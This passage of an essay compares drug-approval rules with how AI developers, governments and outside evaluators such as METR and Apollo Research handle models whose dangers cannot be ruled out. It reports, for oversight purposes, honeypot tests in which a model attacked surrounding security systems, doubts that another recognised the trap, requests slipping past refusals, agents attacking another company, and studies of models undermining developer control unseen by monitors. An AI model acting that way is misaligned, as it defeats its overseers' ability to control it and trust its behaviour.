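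Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from the experiments companies must run before approval, not from the agency's decision. One way to cut that cost is to accept surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, researchers can see whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours much sooner than they can see whether it prevents deaths. But surrogate endpoints give weaker evidence. Cancer drugs often get accelerated approval based on them, and Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events later.

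### What AI developers do when they can't rule a danger out

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so AI models are in a similar legal position to the old chemicals. Developers have instead set their own defaults, and three decisions show how these work when a test is inconclusive.

| Date | Model | What the developer couldn't rule out | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
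| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Treated it as "High" in biology and released it with matching safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" cyber ability, such as sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance | Paused work that didn't meet stricter security rules, then released it in September |

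Anthropic had no proof that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its policy at the time, the company had to show that a model was below the threshold, so it added filters against weapons-related requests and tightened security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent. In its August 2026 statement on Astra, OpenAI said it was applying the principle it had used for biology in 2025.

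Astra is the most informative of the three because OpenAI soon found out whether its caution was justified. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the August finding was preliminary and that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

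OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had checked the most obvious harmless explanation for the high score before acting on the score, whereas Merck and the FDA were slow to check the naproxen explanation for the heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib.

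In all three cases, failure to rule out a danger led to stronger safeguards, whereas under drug law it would have kept the product off the market. Even the confirmed finding on Astra delayed the release by only weeks. FDA also sometimes relies on safeguards instead of keeping a drug off the market. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that controlled who could prescribe it and required precautions against pregnancy. Relying on safeguards is reasonable if they work, but then the developer has to prove that they do.

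Much of that proof consists of further negative results. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model working on very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The older model's result serves as a positive control because it shows that the tests can detect this behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that Astra recognised the trap. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to stop those.

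The safeguards also burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that the limits will prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The monitoring may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. To reduce the harm, OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities first and planned to give more defenders access later.

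### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

A voluntary default lasts only as long as the developer is willing to keep it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do.

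Anthropic can argue, perhaps correctly, that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. But competition is strongest just when a developer is most tempted to rush, so a promise that lapses under competition will often lapse when people need it. Drug companies have less of this problem. The law makes all of them wait for approval, so a company that tests properly doesn't lose its market to one that skips the tests.

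### Would drug-style approval suit frontier AI?

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Congress that AI needed a regulator like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell think simply copying the FDA would suit AI poorly, but they don't rule out approval for AI, and they stress that conditions might change.

A drug that FDA approves is the same molecule whoever sells it, but users and companies can retrain an AI model or build new software around it. A regulator would have to decide when the result counts as a new product. If it ignored new software, it would miss large changes in ability, such as GPT-4 Turbo's gain on the buffer overflow tests, but if it required a new approval for every change, it would never finish its work. The company that makes the change may also know too little about the original model to test the new version properly.

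Unlike a failed drug kept on a shelf, an unreleased AI model can still cause harm, for example if thieves copy it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs as well as sales. In 2026, several models attacked outside systems before their release.

Their more serious objection concerns uncertainty. Toxicologists know that many drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, which usually happens often enough for statistics to work. An AI regulator may be able to list the possible disasters but not give them probabilities, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. The formula at the start of this section then has no good value for p. The list may also leave out some disasters. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on US mortgage institutions before the 2008 financial crisis. The institutions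 could pass because nobody had tested them against a large enough fall in house prices.

Uncertainty mainly means that a regulator couldn't treat a clean set of AI tests as it treats a good set of drug trials. It doesn't mean that regulators should ban anything that might conceivably end the world, which Carpenter and Ezell warn against, or that developers should be free to release what they like, since a release also rests on a guess about p.

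Approval also has to be enforceable. The US employs over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. A developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules. But the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and if costs keep rising, regulators may have only a few companies to watch.

Carpenter and Ezell would still match required tests to decisions, but they would let the system develop over time. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and added review before sale only in the 1930s. They suggest that registration, reporting rules and better evaluations could teach AI regulators what an approval process should measure. Countries might also copy stricter rules rather than weaker ones, as Europe did when it moved closer to American drug standards. They acknowledge that,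 under this plan, a catastrophe may come before regulators have learned enough.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to prove that a model is safe before regulators approve its release, with a second approval required for high-risk uses. It bases this proposal on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices, arguing that the most capable AI models are at least as complex as those devices and possibly as dangerous. Regulators would examine the safety evidence themselves and fund outside tests with compulsory industry fees. The institute notes that Britain's nuclear regulator has about 700 staff and its aviation regulator over 1,000, so a serious AI regulator would be large. It also concedes that high compliance costs could protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals.

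The AI Now Institute agrees that a regulator has the most power before a product is sold, but it thinks FDA's methods work best for particular applications. A regulator can check whether a tool that reads X-rays finds tumours, but it can't easily list everything that could go wrong with a general model. The institute adds that FDA weighs benefits as well as harms, and there is little agreement on how to measure the benefits of AI. This makes D in the formula above nearly as hard to estimate as H.

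Both institutes are partly right, because they are thinking of different harms. Application-level approval suits mistakes in medicine or hiring, where the product has a stated purpose. It would do little about someone who uses a general chatbot to plan a biological attack, since no company would submit that use for approval. Only approval of the model itself would help against that danger, though it is harder to set up.

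### A gate without a stated standard

The US government has been vetting models informally. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes what happened in 2026 after an executive order set up supposedly voluntary evaluations. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the US. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable came back weeks later with new restrictions. OpenAI also delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request.

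Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but argues that this arrangement may be worse. Outsiders do not know why the models were judged too dangerous, or why they were later judged safe enough to return. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert-led evaluation. By contrast, when the FDA turns down a drug, the company can read the reasons and appeal. Cato fears that officials without published criteria could punish companies they dislike, and it wants Congress to write a law with clear limits.

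The government may have had good reasons that it couldn't make public, since a full description of a weakness can help attackers. But it could still publish a standard. Without one, a developer doesn't know which capability to test for or how many clean trials would be enough, so even an excellent negative result can't settle the question. A secret standard also gives companies less reason to pay for good tests, because they can't tell whether the tests will help.

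### Who designs, runs and interprets the tests?

Drug companies, like AI developers, run most of their own tests. AI evaluation differs from drug testing in who controls the other steps.

| Step | New drug | Frontier AI model in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the pass mark | Regulators, usually before the study | The developer |
| Designs and runs the test | The company, under rules and inspection | Mostly the developer, with some outside tests |
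| Interprets the result | The regulator, from detailed data | The developer, though some outsiders can publish another view |
| Decides on release | The regulator | The developer, unless the government steps in |

The third row matters because, if only the developer sees the data, nobody can notice a disagreement like the one between drug companies and regulators over the same rat studies.

Outside evaluators used to see little beyond the finished model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a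 model, and prompting the finished model wouldn't reveal a gap in that monitoring.

Access has since improved, most of all at Anthropic. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In October 2026 it let METR staff work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far.

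Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews of biological risk, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. This weakens negative results in particular, because if a company can block publication, readers may see the clean reviews but not the others, as happened with drug trials before public registration. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator without shares can still want to be invited back.

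OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with more limited access. Each of its four evaluators has a particular job:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations.
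- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the evaluators' scope is very narrow, most can't talk freely to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

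Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, which is more than they learn from most model reports.

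Apollo will examine four claims, three of them negative: that training didn't encourage models to undermine control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, and that it hasn't happened during internal use. The fourth is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour if it occurred. The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan against its developers without leaving visible traces, the absence of observed incidents during internal use is much weaker evidence.

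These programmes mostly cover alignment and safeguards, so they do less to check a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The deeper access that Charnock and colleagues propose is still important for checking that claim. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer could offer much less than Charnock and colleagues propose and still say it had complied.

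No outside evaluator can stop Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing a model. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because she found the evidence inadequate. If METR finds a developer's evidence inadequate, it can publish its objections, but the developer can still release the model.
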